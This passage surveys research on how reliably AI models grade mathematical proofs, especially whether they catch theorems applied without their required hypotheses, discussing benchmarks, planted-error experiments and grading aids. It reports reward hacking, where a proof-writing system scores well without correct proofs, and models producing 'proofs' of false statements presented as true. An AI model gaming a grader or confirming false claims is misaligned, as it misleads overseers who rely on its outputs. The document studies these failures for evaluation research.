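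The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. The published example of an "incomplete argument" is a proof that takes limits at two points without ensuring that a distribution function is continuous there. Continuity at those points is a hypothesis, so the error could also be labeled an unchecked hypothesis. When random variables converge in distribution, their distribution functions are guaranteed to converge only where the limiting function is continuous. For example, a variable that always equals 1/n converges to one that always equals 0, but its probability of being at most 0 is 0 for every n, while the limiting variable's is 1.

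The example of an "unjustified logical leap" is similar. A proof assumes that an invariant subspace, which a linear operator maps into itself, splits into pieces that each lie in one eigenspace. This is true for diagonalisable operators but false in general. For a shear of the plane, the whole plane is invariant but the only eigenspace is a line. An annotator who had the theorem for diagonalisable operators in mind could call the error a misapplication, while one who saw only an unsupported claim would call it a leap.

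Logical leaps and incomplete arguments account for 65 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 112 misses. Between 1 and 66 of the misses (1% to 59%) could concern unmet hypotheses, depending on how many of those 65 involve a missing condition. The true number is probably well above 1, because a proof that ignores a condition usually contains no false statement about it, so the gap looks like a logical leap. To find the number, someone would have to reread the 65 proofs and identify which theorem each step needs.

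### A graph that has to be connected

Gonzalez and colleagues had five models attempt their 272 university-level problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Then 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI judges marked the same proofs.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 72.2%. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is close to the experts' only because its mistakes partly cancel. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed, so out of 1,000 proofs it would wrongly pass about 128 and wrongly fail about 83. GPT-5.2 Pro rejected 62% of the proofs that the experts failed, DeepSeek-V3 60% and Llama 4 Maverick 25%.

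The judges had to give a score before explaining it, which may have made their grading worse. But even in runs with a written critique, Gonzalez and colleagues often saw a judge describe a serious flaw and still give a generous score.

One of their graph theory problems depends on a missing condition. A plane graph divides the plane into regions called faces. Its dual has one vertex in each face and one edge across each original edge. The expert's definition also requires the dual to have as many faces as the original graph has vertices, which is true only if the original graph is connected. A graph made of two separate triangles has six vertices, six edges and three faces (the two insides and the outside). Its dual has three vertices and six edges, so by Euler's formula it has 2 − 3 + 6 = 5 faces, one fewer than the definition requires.

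None of the five models' proofs used connectivity, and the expert gave each of them 0.5. A judge gave one of these proofs 0.9, which is a pass, and called the construction "mathematically sound". (The paper names this judge as Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the Claude model on its list of judges is Opus 4.5.) A proof that never uses connectivity would apply equally well to two separate triangles, where the result is false, so the expert could tell that the proof was wrong without finding a false sentence in it. A grader could run the same test by listing the conditions that a result needs and checking where the proof uses each one.

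Judges can also miss a false condition that the proof states openly. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. In one attempt, the expert identified the major mistake as the claim that K[x,y], the ring of polynomials in two variables over a field, is a principal ideal domain, meaning that each of its ideals can be generated by one polynomial. This is false because no single polynomial generates the ideal of polynomials with zero constant term. Gonzalez and colleagues report that nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs of the false statement. The task presented the statement as true, which may have encouraged these scores.

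In another case, the judge GPT-5.2 Pro detected the failure but gave half marks for the part that worked. The task was to construct a function that belongs to the space L^p but to no other space L^q. (A function is in L^p if the p-th power of its absolute value has a finite integral.) The judge correctly identified that the proposed function also belongs to L^q for every q below p. A pass-or-fail test counts the score of 0.5 as a detected failure, but if the same score served as a reward in training, the model that wrote the proof would receive half the maximum reward.

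Gonzalez and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases show that such misses happen, but not how often. The overall catch rates cover errors of every kind.

### Rejecting valid proofs

Graders also reject valid proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 94 of them because it was too strict. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a grader rejected a valid stability argument for using a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the 94 rejections were about an unchecked hypothesis.

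The instructions may partly explain why graders reject valid proofs. They require the grader to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justifies it, and to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified. A grader that follows them will reject some proofs in which a hypothesis is true but unverified. But Claude Opus 4.8 had the same instructions and rejected very few valid proofs, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs. It rejected five of those because it insisted on one of two equivalent conventions, such as building a standard family of sets from open intervals when closed ones work just as well.

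How strictly the models graded university-level proofs depended on the subject. DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs in complex analysis 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did on average. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts accept implicit steps in standard contour integrals. A typical implicit step is that the integral over a large arc tends to 0. This requires the function to decay fast enough, which a specialist can often see at a glance. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high. When Gonzalez and colleagues switched to their stricter course rubric, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly passed fewer proofs (35.1%, down from 39.6%) but wrongly failed more (16.1%, up from 12.3%). The human grades still followed the expert rubric, so some of the extra failures may be correct under the stricter one.

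*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) takes lemmas, the smaller results that support a main theorem, from new research preprints and asks models to prove them. In one experiment, a judge marks each step separately, and a proof passes only if every step does. In the one rejection the paper documents in detail, GPT-5, acting as judge, rejected its own correct proof of a lemma about group actions on compact spaces because of one remark.

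In terms of distance, the proof takes all points within δ of a point y and remarks that any two of them are within δ of each other. This is false in general, since two points on opposite sides of y can be almost 2δ apart. But the proof only compares these points with y, so the argument holds without the remark. GPT-5 wrote that the main argument was correct and that "this inclusion is not used later", but still marked the step incorrect. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the whole proof.

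Peyronnet and colleagues blame the step-by-step rule, which gives a judge no way to mark an error as harmless. When GPT-5.5 judged its own proofs of 120 lemmas, it accepted 49 when judging each proof as a whole but 25 when judging step by step. No human has graded these proofs, so some of the extra rejections may be correct. The same difficulty arises when a grader checks every condition of every theorem that a proof cites. The grader must also check whether the proof needs the theorem, or it will reject sound proofs for misquoting theorems they don't need.

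Whether GPT-5 was wrong to reject the proof depends on the marking standard. Under Kong and colleagues' strict rule, the false remark could well make the proof invalid, and the rejection would then count as correctly detecting an error.

### Better provers and stricter graders

Kong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.784 between proving skill and catching errors on 31 exam problems, but part of it may reflect strictness rather than skill at spotting errors. On those problems, the better provers tended to reject more of everything (the correlation between proving skill and acceptance rate was −0.492). The 0.784 is based on catch credit, which reduces the effect of strictness but doesn't remove it, because a rejection with largely wrong reasons still earns half credit.

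GPT-5.5-xhigh had the best proving score on these problems, 62%, and the highest catch credit, 64%, but it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 came third in proving with 51%. It accepted 96% of the valid proofs and had a catch credit of 47%. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored only 36% in proving, had the highest balanced F1, 68%. The models graded 91 proofs, about half of them valid, so each of these rates is based on only about 45 proofs.

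Choosing the strongest prover as the grader is sensible if missed errors are the main worry, but it may be a poor choice if valid proofs are scarce. A strong prover may also miss mistakes that it rarely makes itself. GPT-5.5-xhigh left out a necessary part of the argument in only one of its own 94 failed proofs, but as a grader it accepted 14 proofs by other models with that fault. The two counts come from different sets of proofs, so the comparison is only rough.

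### Lemmas and proofs from current research

People most need help checking proofs in research mathematics, where expert grades are scarcest. In the batch from April 2026, Peyronnet and colleagues had three models judge the same proofs. Gemini 3.1 accepted 83 of its own 120 proofs, while GPT-5.5 accepted 37 of the same 120. One of the two judges was therefore wrong on at least 46 proofs. Without human grades, nobody can tell how often Gemini missed an error and how often GPT-5.5 objected to a sound proof.

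Experts did check 44 proofs from an earlier batch, from September 2025, that AI judges had accepted. Each model had judged its own proofs. The experts found that 83% of the proofs accepted by GPT-5 were correct, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are rough because the experts reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model. They didn't review rejected proofs, so the share of wrong proofs that the models caught is unknown.

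Peyronnet and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to detecting missing conditions, though in statements rather than proofs. A lemma in a paper often depends on assumptions and definitions given pages earlier. In their system, one model collects these, and a judge then decides whether the lemma is complete. GPT-5 judged 254 lemmas that Gemini 2.5 Pro had assembled and approved. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5 on all 183 lemmas it called complete, but thought that 17 of the 71 it called incomplete were complete.

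On these figures, GPT-5 caught all 54 incomplete statements and accepted 92% of the complete ones, which is far better than any grader of proofs in this section. But the test counts missing definitions as well as missing assumptions, and an undefined symbol is much easier to notice than a missing assumption. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. These figures imply that 79% of the lemmas Gemini had approved were complete, whereas another table gives 96.5%. Still, the result suggests that a model can be good at spotting what is missing when that is its only task.

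Barkallah and colleagues built a small benchmark of full research proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems and has two or three mathematicians referee each attempt. They told graders to check that the proof uses every cited result correctly, to look up cited definitions on the web and to search for counterexamples. These instructions address unmet hypotheses more directly than those of the other benchmarks. But the researchers left out one system whose proofs were full of errors, which left only 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, so a single verdict on a correct proof changes the acceptance rate for correct proofs by 33 percentage points.

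## Controlled experiments with planted errors and removed conditions

### Why plant an error?

Expert marks on naturally occurring errors haven't produced a catch rate for unmet hypotheses, mainly because nobody knows how many unmet hypotheses the marked proofs contain. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They usually take a correct proof, change one thing and keep the original for comparison. If a grader accepts the original and rejects the altered copy, the change explains the difference. Researchers can also plant as many errors of a rare type as the test needs, including ones that experts would miss. When experts overlook an error in a benchmark of natural proofs, they label the proof "valid", and a grader that finds the error loses marks.

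Planting errors has drawbacks, though. To plant a use of Dini's theorem on an open interval, someone has to remember that the theorem requires compactness. An author who makes this mistake by accident has probably forgotten the condition, so planted errors may not cover the conditions that are hardest to think of. An edit can also leave traces, such as a later line that refers to a deleted sentence, and a grader may react to the trace instead of the error. If the original solution is well known, a grader may remember it and spot the difference without following the argument.

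All of this would make planted errors easier to catch than natural ones. But they could also be harder to catch, because a planted error sits in an otherwise expert solution, while a poor natural proof often has several flaws.

### Forty-eight altered Olympiad solutions

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* introduces Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers started from correct solutions and a marking scheme. For each altered solution, they drew a target grade from 0 to 7 at random and inserted errors, such as imprecise notation or an unjustified use of a lemma, that should lower the grade to that target. Two experts then graded every solution independently and resolved their disagreements.

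The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa. Let Oᵢⱼ be the number of solutions to which one grader gives i points and the other gives j. Let Eᵢⱼ be the number one would expect if both graders kept their overall mix of grades but handed them out at random. Then

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

The agreement score is 1 when graders always agree and about 0 when they agree only by chance. It squares the size of each disagreement, so a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point one. The two experts scored 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

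With a reference solution and the marking scheme, the best AI grader reached 0.69 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over 16 gradings). The gap between 0.69 and 0.76 is small for a test with 48 solutions to six problems. With only the problem and the solution, the best grader reached 0.53 (GPT-5 Mini, also averaged). This second setup is closer to research, where there is no reference solution. The 20 models tested don't include the strongest ones of late 2026.

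The researchers count 18 misapplied theorems, about a quarter of the planted errors, along with 27 logical gaps, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Two of these categories come close to the distinction between unmet and unverified hypotheses. A "misapplied theorem" has the wrong preconditions or is the wrong theorem altogether. An "incomplete justification" is technically correct but doesn't explain all of its conditions or steps.

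Trojan-Bench provides no catch rate for misapplied theorems, because neither the paper nor its appendices give grading results by type of error. The rate might be hard to extract from the data because graders score whole solutions, and the 48 solutions contain 71 errors, so a low grade doesn't show which error the grader found. With only 18 cases, the estimate would also be rough. If a grader caught 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would be about 44% to 84%.

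### Credit for a theorem on the wrong graph

The published cases are more informative about theorems. Problem 6 is to share out cupcakes arranged in a circle, given how much each person likes each one. The reference solution applies Hall's theorem to a graph that links people to groups of neighbouring cupcakes worth at least 1 to them. One altered solution links people only to single cupcakes worth at least 1. Someone who values every cupcake at ½ then has no links, so the graph can't be used to find that person a share.

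On altered solutions to this problem that the experts marked 0, the graders' scores were close to 0 without the marking scheme and far too high with it. GPT-5 Mini's average rose from 0.75 points without the scheme to 5.62 with it, and Kimi-K2.5's rose from 0.69 to the full 7.00. With the scheme, GPT-5 Mini still marked the bad definition as wrong and deducted the points for that item, but it gave partial credit for invoking Hall's theorem.

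The researchers picked these cases because the gaps were large. On average, the reference solution and marking scheme improved agreement with the experts by 0.06. But they also made graders more generous, which is more dangerous than harshness when a proof has an unmet hypothesis. Under majority voting, graders gave an average of 1.48 points too many with the scheme and 0.51 too few without it.

### Voting, reward models and a bandit

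Gemini 3 Pro graded each of the 48 solutions 16 times and gave 38 of them the same grade every time, so voting across the repeated grades could do little to correct its leniency.

The researchers also had four small reward models score the 16 gradings (not the proofs themselves) and choose among them. In most cases this was no better than voting, and it was sometimes worse than a single grading.

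Their own method, MABGrader, worked better. It treats grading as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and has to balance trying uncertain options against staying with the best one so far. The options are the eight possible grades. The model first writes a defence of each grade, as if that grade were correct. The same model, now acting as a judge, scores the defences for fairness. At round t, it scores the grade with the highest value of

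average score so far + c√(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has already scored that grade and c is 0.25. The second term favours grades that the judge has rarely scored. The judge makes 16 such scorings for each solution.

The table shows agreement with the experts when the graders had the reference solution and marking scheme. The reward-model row gives the best result of the four for each grader.

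| How the final grade is chosen | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Most common of 16 gradings | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Best reward model chooses among 16 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| MABGrader | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the written defences rather than the bandit formula. With Qwen3.5-27B, scoring every defence five times gave 0.56, nearly the same as MABGrader's 0.57, but took 40 scorings instead of 16. To defend a grade of 0, a model has to look for something that invalidates the proof. On an altered solution to the cupcake problem, Gemini 3 Pro usually gave a 6, but when defending a 0, it argued that Hall's theorem was "meaningless" on the broken graph, and MABGrader chose 0.

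Some of the improvement may just come from stricter grading. When two grades tie, MABGrader picks the lower one. In one published case, the judge gave full scores to the defences of both 5 and 7, and the tie rule produced the 5 that the experts had given. This rule is useful on a dataset full of planted errors, but it would lower the scores of sound proofs. Qwen3.5-27B went from 1.81 points too generous to 0.98 too strict. MABGrader also depends on a reference solution, so nobody could use it in its present form to check a new theorem.

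### Are planted errors easier to find?

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the larger part of Trojan-Bench, 200 flawed solutions to problems from four competitions. For each one, the model receives a problem, a reference solution and the points to lose on each item of the marking scheme. It writes a flawed solution, then criticises and revises it. It stops when it concludes in two critiques in a row that the solution would earn the intended points, or after five rounds.

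The instructions match the error to the number of points lost. For a moderate deduction they suggest "an unverified hypothesis used as if proven", and for a full deduction a theorem "invoked with unmet hypotheses". The generator can therefore produce errors involving unproven or unmet hypotheses, but *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* doesn't report how many it produced. Experts who checked 50 of the solutions gave exactly the intended grade 67% of the time.

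On the same six problems, graders' agreement with the intended grades of these solutions was 0.07 higher than their agreement with the expert grades of the hand-altered ones. Errors planted by a model seem somewhat easier to grade than errors planted by people, although models may also agree more readily with labels that another model produced.

A comparison with natural errors suggests the opposite, that planted errors can be harder to detect. Qwen3.5-9B, used without its reasoning mode, scored 0.02 on the altered Olympiad solutions but 0.70 on ProofBench, a collection of ordinary model-written proofs with expert grades. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.36 and 0.80. This evidence is weak because the two sets differ in their problems and probably in their mix of grades, but it fits the idea that an error is harder to see when the text around it closely follows the reference solution. Training on the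 synthetic solutions hardly changed the 27B model's score on ProofBench but raised the 9B model's to 0.79, so at least some of what the 9B model learned from planted errors carried over to natural ones.

### Judges that supply the missing premise

In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 900 logic puzzles, each with a list of rules and facts in everyday language and a conclusion to derive. Because they generated each puzzle backwards from its conclusion, they know every minimal proof, meaning every set of premises that implies the conclusion but would no longer imply it if any one premise were removed. To check a model's answer, they use a language model to translate it into formal notation and the program Prover9 to test whether each step follows from the premises cited for it.

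In one answer, the model QwQ-32B inferred "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the puzzle's rule that connects the three. Prover9 rejected the step because the two facts alone don't imply the conclusion, but the model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues think that such judges reconstruct a missing rule from the context or their own expectations, and then grade the completed argument instead of the written one. Naik and colleagues saw the same behavior in judges of mathematical proofs.

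This is a single example, and the omission was QwQ-32B's own, not planted. The premise was also unverified rather than unmet. The rule was on the puzzle's list, so the conclusion was true, and many human readers would accept the step. Supplying a missing premise becomes dangerous when the premise is false. To test whether judges do this, someone could also delete the rule from the list, confirm with Prover9 that the conclusion no longer follows from what remains, and see whether the judges still accept the step.

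Wu and colleagues also compared judges with human labels on a larger set of steps. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the labels on 77.3% of steps and Gemini 3 Pro on 86.1%, while Prover9 with DeepSeek's translations agreed on 98.8%. The disagreements include both accepting invalid steps and rejecting valid ones. For example, the DeepSeek judge rejected a valid step because the step combined several inferences.

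### False statements presented as theorems

Every conclusion in LogicGraph is true, but in *BrokenMath* Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) asked models to prove 501 false statements. GPT-5 Mini generated the statements from 2025 competition problems, and an Olympiad medallist refined them. One original problem is to find all functions f from the integers of at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), where c is a fixed positive integer. The altered version is to prove the false claim that such a nonzero function exists.

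Two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote a "proof" of the false statement in 28.5% and 70.1% of cases, respectively. These figures measure how the models performed as provers, not as graders. The typical changes to the statements also introduced wrong answers, nonexistent counterexamples or reversed properties rather than removing conditions. Some statements meant to be false may be true. Another member of the team reviewed 100 of them and found one that looked as if it might be true.

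In one experiment that does involve grading, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem and then chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. This reduced the share of false proofs from 55.5% to 50.2%. Perfect choices would have reduced it to about 43%, so the model's choices achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The model often preferred a proof of a false statement to an answer that pointed out the flaw.

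GPT-5 also tried to prove the false version more often on harder proof problems, 47.2% of the time when it couldn't solve the original version and 20.8% when it could. If graders behave similarly, their catch rates will be lowest on problems they couldn't have solved themselves, which is where people would most like to use them.

The instructions made a large difference for some models. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check that the problem was correct before attempting it, the share of false proofs fell by 34.4 percentage points. Grading prompts usually present the theorem as true. A useful experiment would test whether graders catch more when the prompt says the statement may be false.

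### Removing a hypothesis from a theorem

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying unmet hypotheses, although they train models to refute statements, not to grade proofs. They start with a theorem in the formal language Lean, of the form "for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)". They delete H₁ and ask a model for a counterexample to the weakened statement, an x for which H₂ is true and C is false. Lean checks the model's proof that the counterexample works.

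Any such x must also violate H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would imply C(x). For example, the powers xⁿ on (0,1) are a counterexample to Dini's theorem without its compactness condition.

Deleting a hypothesis does not always make a theorem false, since some theorems assume more than they need. Li and colleagues first remove any hypothesis that the existing proof doesn't use. Another proof might not need all the remaining hypotheses, so they treat a statement as false only once Lean has verified a counterexample.

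The method produced about 575,000 weakened statements. During training, a model earned 0.8 for a verified proof that H₂ holds and C fails, and 0.2 for a verified proof that H₁ fails. The smaller reward gives the model something to learn from when the full problem is too hard. It also separates violating a condition from making the conclusion fail, a distinction that matters for graders. If the deleted condition is the dominating function in the dominated convergence theorem, the tall spikes would earn both rewards. The slow spikes would earn only the smaller one, because they violate the condition but their integrals still tend to 0.

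Models trained with both rewards found a verified counterexample for 49% of held-out statements on the first attempt and for 54% within nine attempts. Models trained with the main reward alone did so for 43% and 47%. The paper corrects an earlier mistake in how it formulated the target. If the experiments used the corrected target, at least 54% of the held-out statements are false, and the rest are either true or too hard for these fairly small models to refute.

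A further test used about 3,000 problems taken from the reasoning steps of an automated prover, to see whether counterexamples could expose bad steps. The trained models refuted 213 at the first attempt and 295 within nine, compared with 144 and 234 for the best other systems. Nobody knows how many of the 3,000 are false, so these results don't show what share of the false steps the models caught. A verified counterexample proves that a step is false, provided the formal statement matches what the author meant, but a failed search is only weak evidence that a step is sound.

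### A matched-pair test

None of these experiments measures how often graders catch an unmet hypothesis. Saldivar and Slivinski came closer, with 13 of 14 planted misapplications caught, but a sample that small is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%. Xu and colleagues altered statements so that a lemma no longer applied, but their models judged the lemma rather than a finished proof.

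A direct test would use pairs of proofs with the same wording, in which a cited theorem's condition holds in one setting and fails in the other. For example, let fₙ be a spike on (0,1/n) and 0 elsewhere, for n ≥ 3, with only the height of the spike differing between the two settings. Both proofs would read, "The functions are measurable and tend to 0 at every point. By dominated convergence, their integrals tend to 0."

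| Height of fₙ on (0,1/n) | Is there an integrable dominating function? | Do the integrals tend to 0? | What the grader should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | Yes, 1/√x | Yes | Accept the step |
| n/log n | No | Yes | Report that the theorem does not apply |
| n | No | No | Reject the step |

In the top row, the function 1/√x dominates every fₙ because fₙ(x) is nonzero only when n < 1/x, and the integral of 1/√x over (0,1) is 2. None of the three proofs mentions domination, so a grader can't get the right answers by looking for a missing sentence. A grader that checks only whether the conclusion is true will get the middle row wrong.

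For a pair such as √n and n, the grader gains a point if it accepts the valid proof and rejects the invalid one, loses a point if it does the reverse, and gets nothing if it gives both the same verdict. Its average score is the share of valid proofs that it accepts minus the share of invalid proofs that it accepts. If a is the acceptance rate and c the catch rate, this is

a − (1 − c) = a + c − 1.

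A grader that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0 on average. A rejection should count only if the stated reason identifies the failed condition.

The method of Li and colleagues could supply many of the pairs. A verified counterexample provides an object that satisfies every condition except the deleted one, and the conclusion is false for that object. Someone would then find a similar object that satisfies all the conditions and write the same argument about both. If a model can prove only that an object fails the deleted condition, and someone can prove the conclusion for it another way, the object belongs in the middle row of the table. Lean can confirm these labels, so they wouldn't depend on an expert's judgement about whether a condition holds.

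Changing what the grader sees would help locate the cause of a miss. One group of graders could get only the theorem's name, another its full statement, and a third the full statement with an instruction to check each condition. If quoting the theorem raises the catch rate a lot, the main problem was recall. If adding the instruction raises it further, the graders knew the conditions but weren't comparing them with the setting. The remaining misses are probably failures to work out whether a condition holds, and they should become more common as the conditions get harder to decide. Another version of the invalid proof could falsely state that a dominating function exists, to test whether graders are better at rejecting a false claim than at noticing a missing one.

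A researcher needs roughly 320 invalid proofs to measure a catch rate of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, and about 320 more for each type of condition measured separately. The proofs should cover many theorems, because a model that cannot recall one condition of a theorem will fail on every pair built from that theorem.

Some of the pairs should start from real mistakes by people or models. A researcher could take a proof that already has an unmet hypothesis and change the setting until the hypothesis holds, which produces a valid proof to pair with the invalid one. The researcher wouldn't have to think of a condition to break, so the test could include the conditions that authors actually forget.

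## Experiments on rubrics and reference solutions

A grader that sees only a problem and a proof has to work out which conditions matter. To help, developers often provide a reference solution, which is known to be correct, and a marking scheme. Several groups have measured how much these aids improve grading overall, but none reports separate results for unmet hypotheses. The evidence on missing conditions therefore comes from a few published cases and from the wording of the schemes and instructions.

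### From a problem to a score

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a collection of 435 proofs written by three models for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each problem's reference solution into a marking scheme with checkpoints worth seven points in total, a list of remarks that earn no points, and deductions for typical mistakes. Experts used the scheme as a guide and marked each proof from 0 to 7. When two experts marked the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. An AI grader receives the problem, the reference solution, the scheme and the candidate proof. It decides which checkpoints the proof has earned, applies any deductions and returns a score with reasons.

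One published grading scheme is for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. In the problem, P is a polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0, and for some fixed k < n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

The reference solution reduces the problem to n = k + 1 and assumes that all the roots are real, so that P is a product of factors x + r₁, …, x + rₙ. Leaving out one factor at a time gives n polynomials. Each has a zero coefficient in one of only n − 2 positions, so two of them share a position. If b and b′ are the coefficients of two neighbouring powers in the product of the other n − 2 factors, this means that

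r₁b + b′ = 0 and r₂b + b′ = 0.

Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)b = 0, so b and b′ are both zero. A final lemma shows this is impossible for a polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct. The scheme gives one point for the reduction and two each for the shared position, the neighbouring zeros and the lemma.

The subtraction proves that b = 0 only if r₁ ≠ r₂. The scheme names this condition and deducts one point as a "minor gap" if the proof doesn't use it. Naming the condition helps because the grader then knows to look for it. One point is also a fair deduction if the author divides by r₁ − r₂ without comment, since the problem rules out repeated roots and the author has only failed to verify the condition.

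But a proof that never uses the distinctness of the roots must contain a fatal error, because the result is false for repeated roots. For example, (x + 1)²(x − 2)² has only real roots, but its only cubic divisors are constant multiples of x³ − 3x − 2 and x³ − 3x² + 4, and each has a zero coefficient. A grader that applies the one-point deduction literally could take only one point off an argument that would prove a false statement equally well.

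### Grading with and without each aid

ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues built, runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median score. Its scores differ from the experts' by 0.926 points on average and are within one point of them 77.7% of the time. The table shows the average error for single gradings by four of the six models they compared. The number in brackets is how much too high (+) or too low (−) the model's scores were on average.

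| What the grader sees besides the problem and proof | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.71 (+1.03) | 2.11 (+1.50) | 2.84 (+2.58) |
| Reference solution | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 2.74 (+2.45) |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.30 (+0.42) |
| Both | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.06 (+0.30) | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

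Most of the improvement comes from the marking scheme. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six models more generous, but only o3 more accurate. Overall, the scheme and reference solution made graders stricter here but more lenient on Trojan-Bench. This is probably because Trojan-Bench's altered solutions follow the reference closely and so seem to meet most of the checkpoints, while an ordinary bad proof meets few of them.

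It is less clear whether the aids help graders find errors. The experts had used the same schemes, so the scheme also shows a grader how the experts were likely to divide the points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote them. *The Open Proof Corpus* includes a more direct test, in which judges only had to decide whether a proof was correct. A reference solution changed the accuracy of eight judges by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and GPT-5's by only −0.3. With 292 proofs, differences of this size could be due to chance.

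The two results are compatible. Without aids, o3 overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. This is a large error on a seven-point scale, but it is often too small to turn a fail into a pass.

Ma and colleagues also had graders choose the best of 16 proofs that o3 had written for each of 29 problems. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 out of 7 in human marking. The choices of a naive grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and always picking the proof with the highest human mark would have given 4.62. Part of ProofGrader's lead comes from its finer scale, because the naive grader can't rank the proofs it accepts. Choosing the best proof is also different from checking that it is valid. The 4.62 average implies that at least 10 of the 29 problems had no proof with full marks, and on those even a perfect selector would have returned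 a flawed proof.

### Cheap judges and consistent judges

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of Olympiad proofs with human grades, along with an automatic proof grader whose scores correlate with experts' scores at 0.93 to 0.96. Such a correlation is little evidence that the grader catches rare errors such as unmet hypotheses. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that this grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, and recommends treating a gap between the automatic and human grades as a possible sign of reward hacking, meaning that the proof-writing system has found a way to score well without writing correct proofs.

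*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used IMO-GradingBench to test whether cheap open-weight models can replace expensive ones. The judges were given the reference solution but not the marking scheme, and a score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Failing every proof would have matched it 71.5% of the time. Grading the 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

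Only the cheap models graded all 1,000 proofs. The rates below follow from Grayzel's precision and recall figures.

| Judge | Catch rate | Acceptance rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90% | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 89% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72% | 95% | 82% |
| Majority of the three | 84% | 91% | 87% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 93% | 78% | 85% |

These catch rates are higher than those in Kong and colleagues' benchmark of advanced mathematics, but the problems are easier, the judges had a reference solution, and a proof with a small slip could still pass. The strictest rule wrongly passed 45 proofs. Human graders had given 32 of them a 4 or 5, which the judges had to round up or down because they could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. The other 13 had human grades of 3 or lower. Grayzel doesn't report how many of the 45 misapplied a theorem.

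Naik and colleagues tested small and frontier models without a reference solution or marking scheme. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to give the same verdict on a proof three times in a row. Grayzel suggests that cheap judges caught up in the later study because the reference solution made grading easier. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their models and passing standards.

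Self-consistency is useful for spotting random slips, but not for finding a condition that the grader always forgets.

### A theorem that the marking scheme doesn't mention

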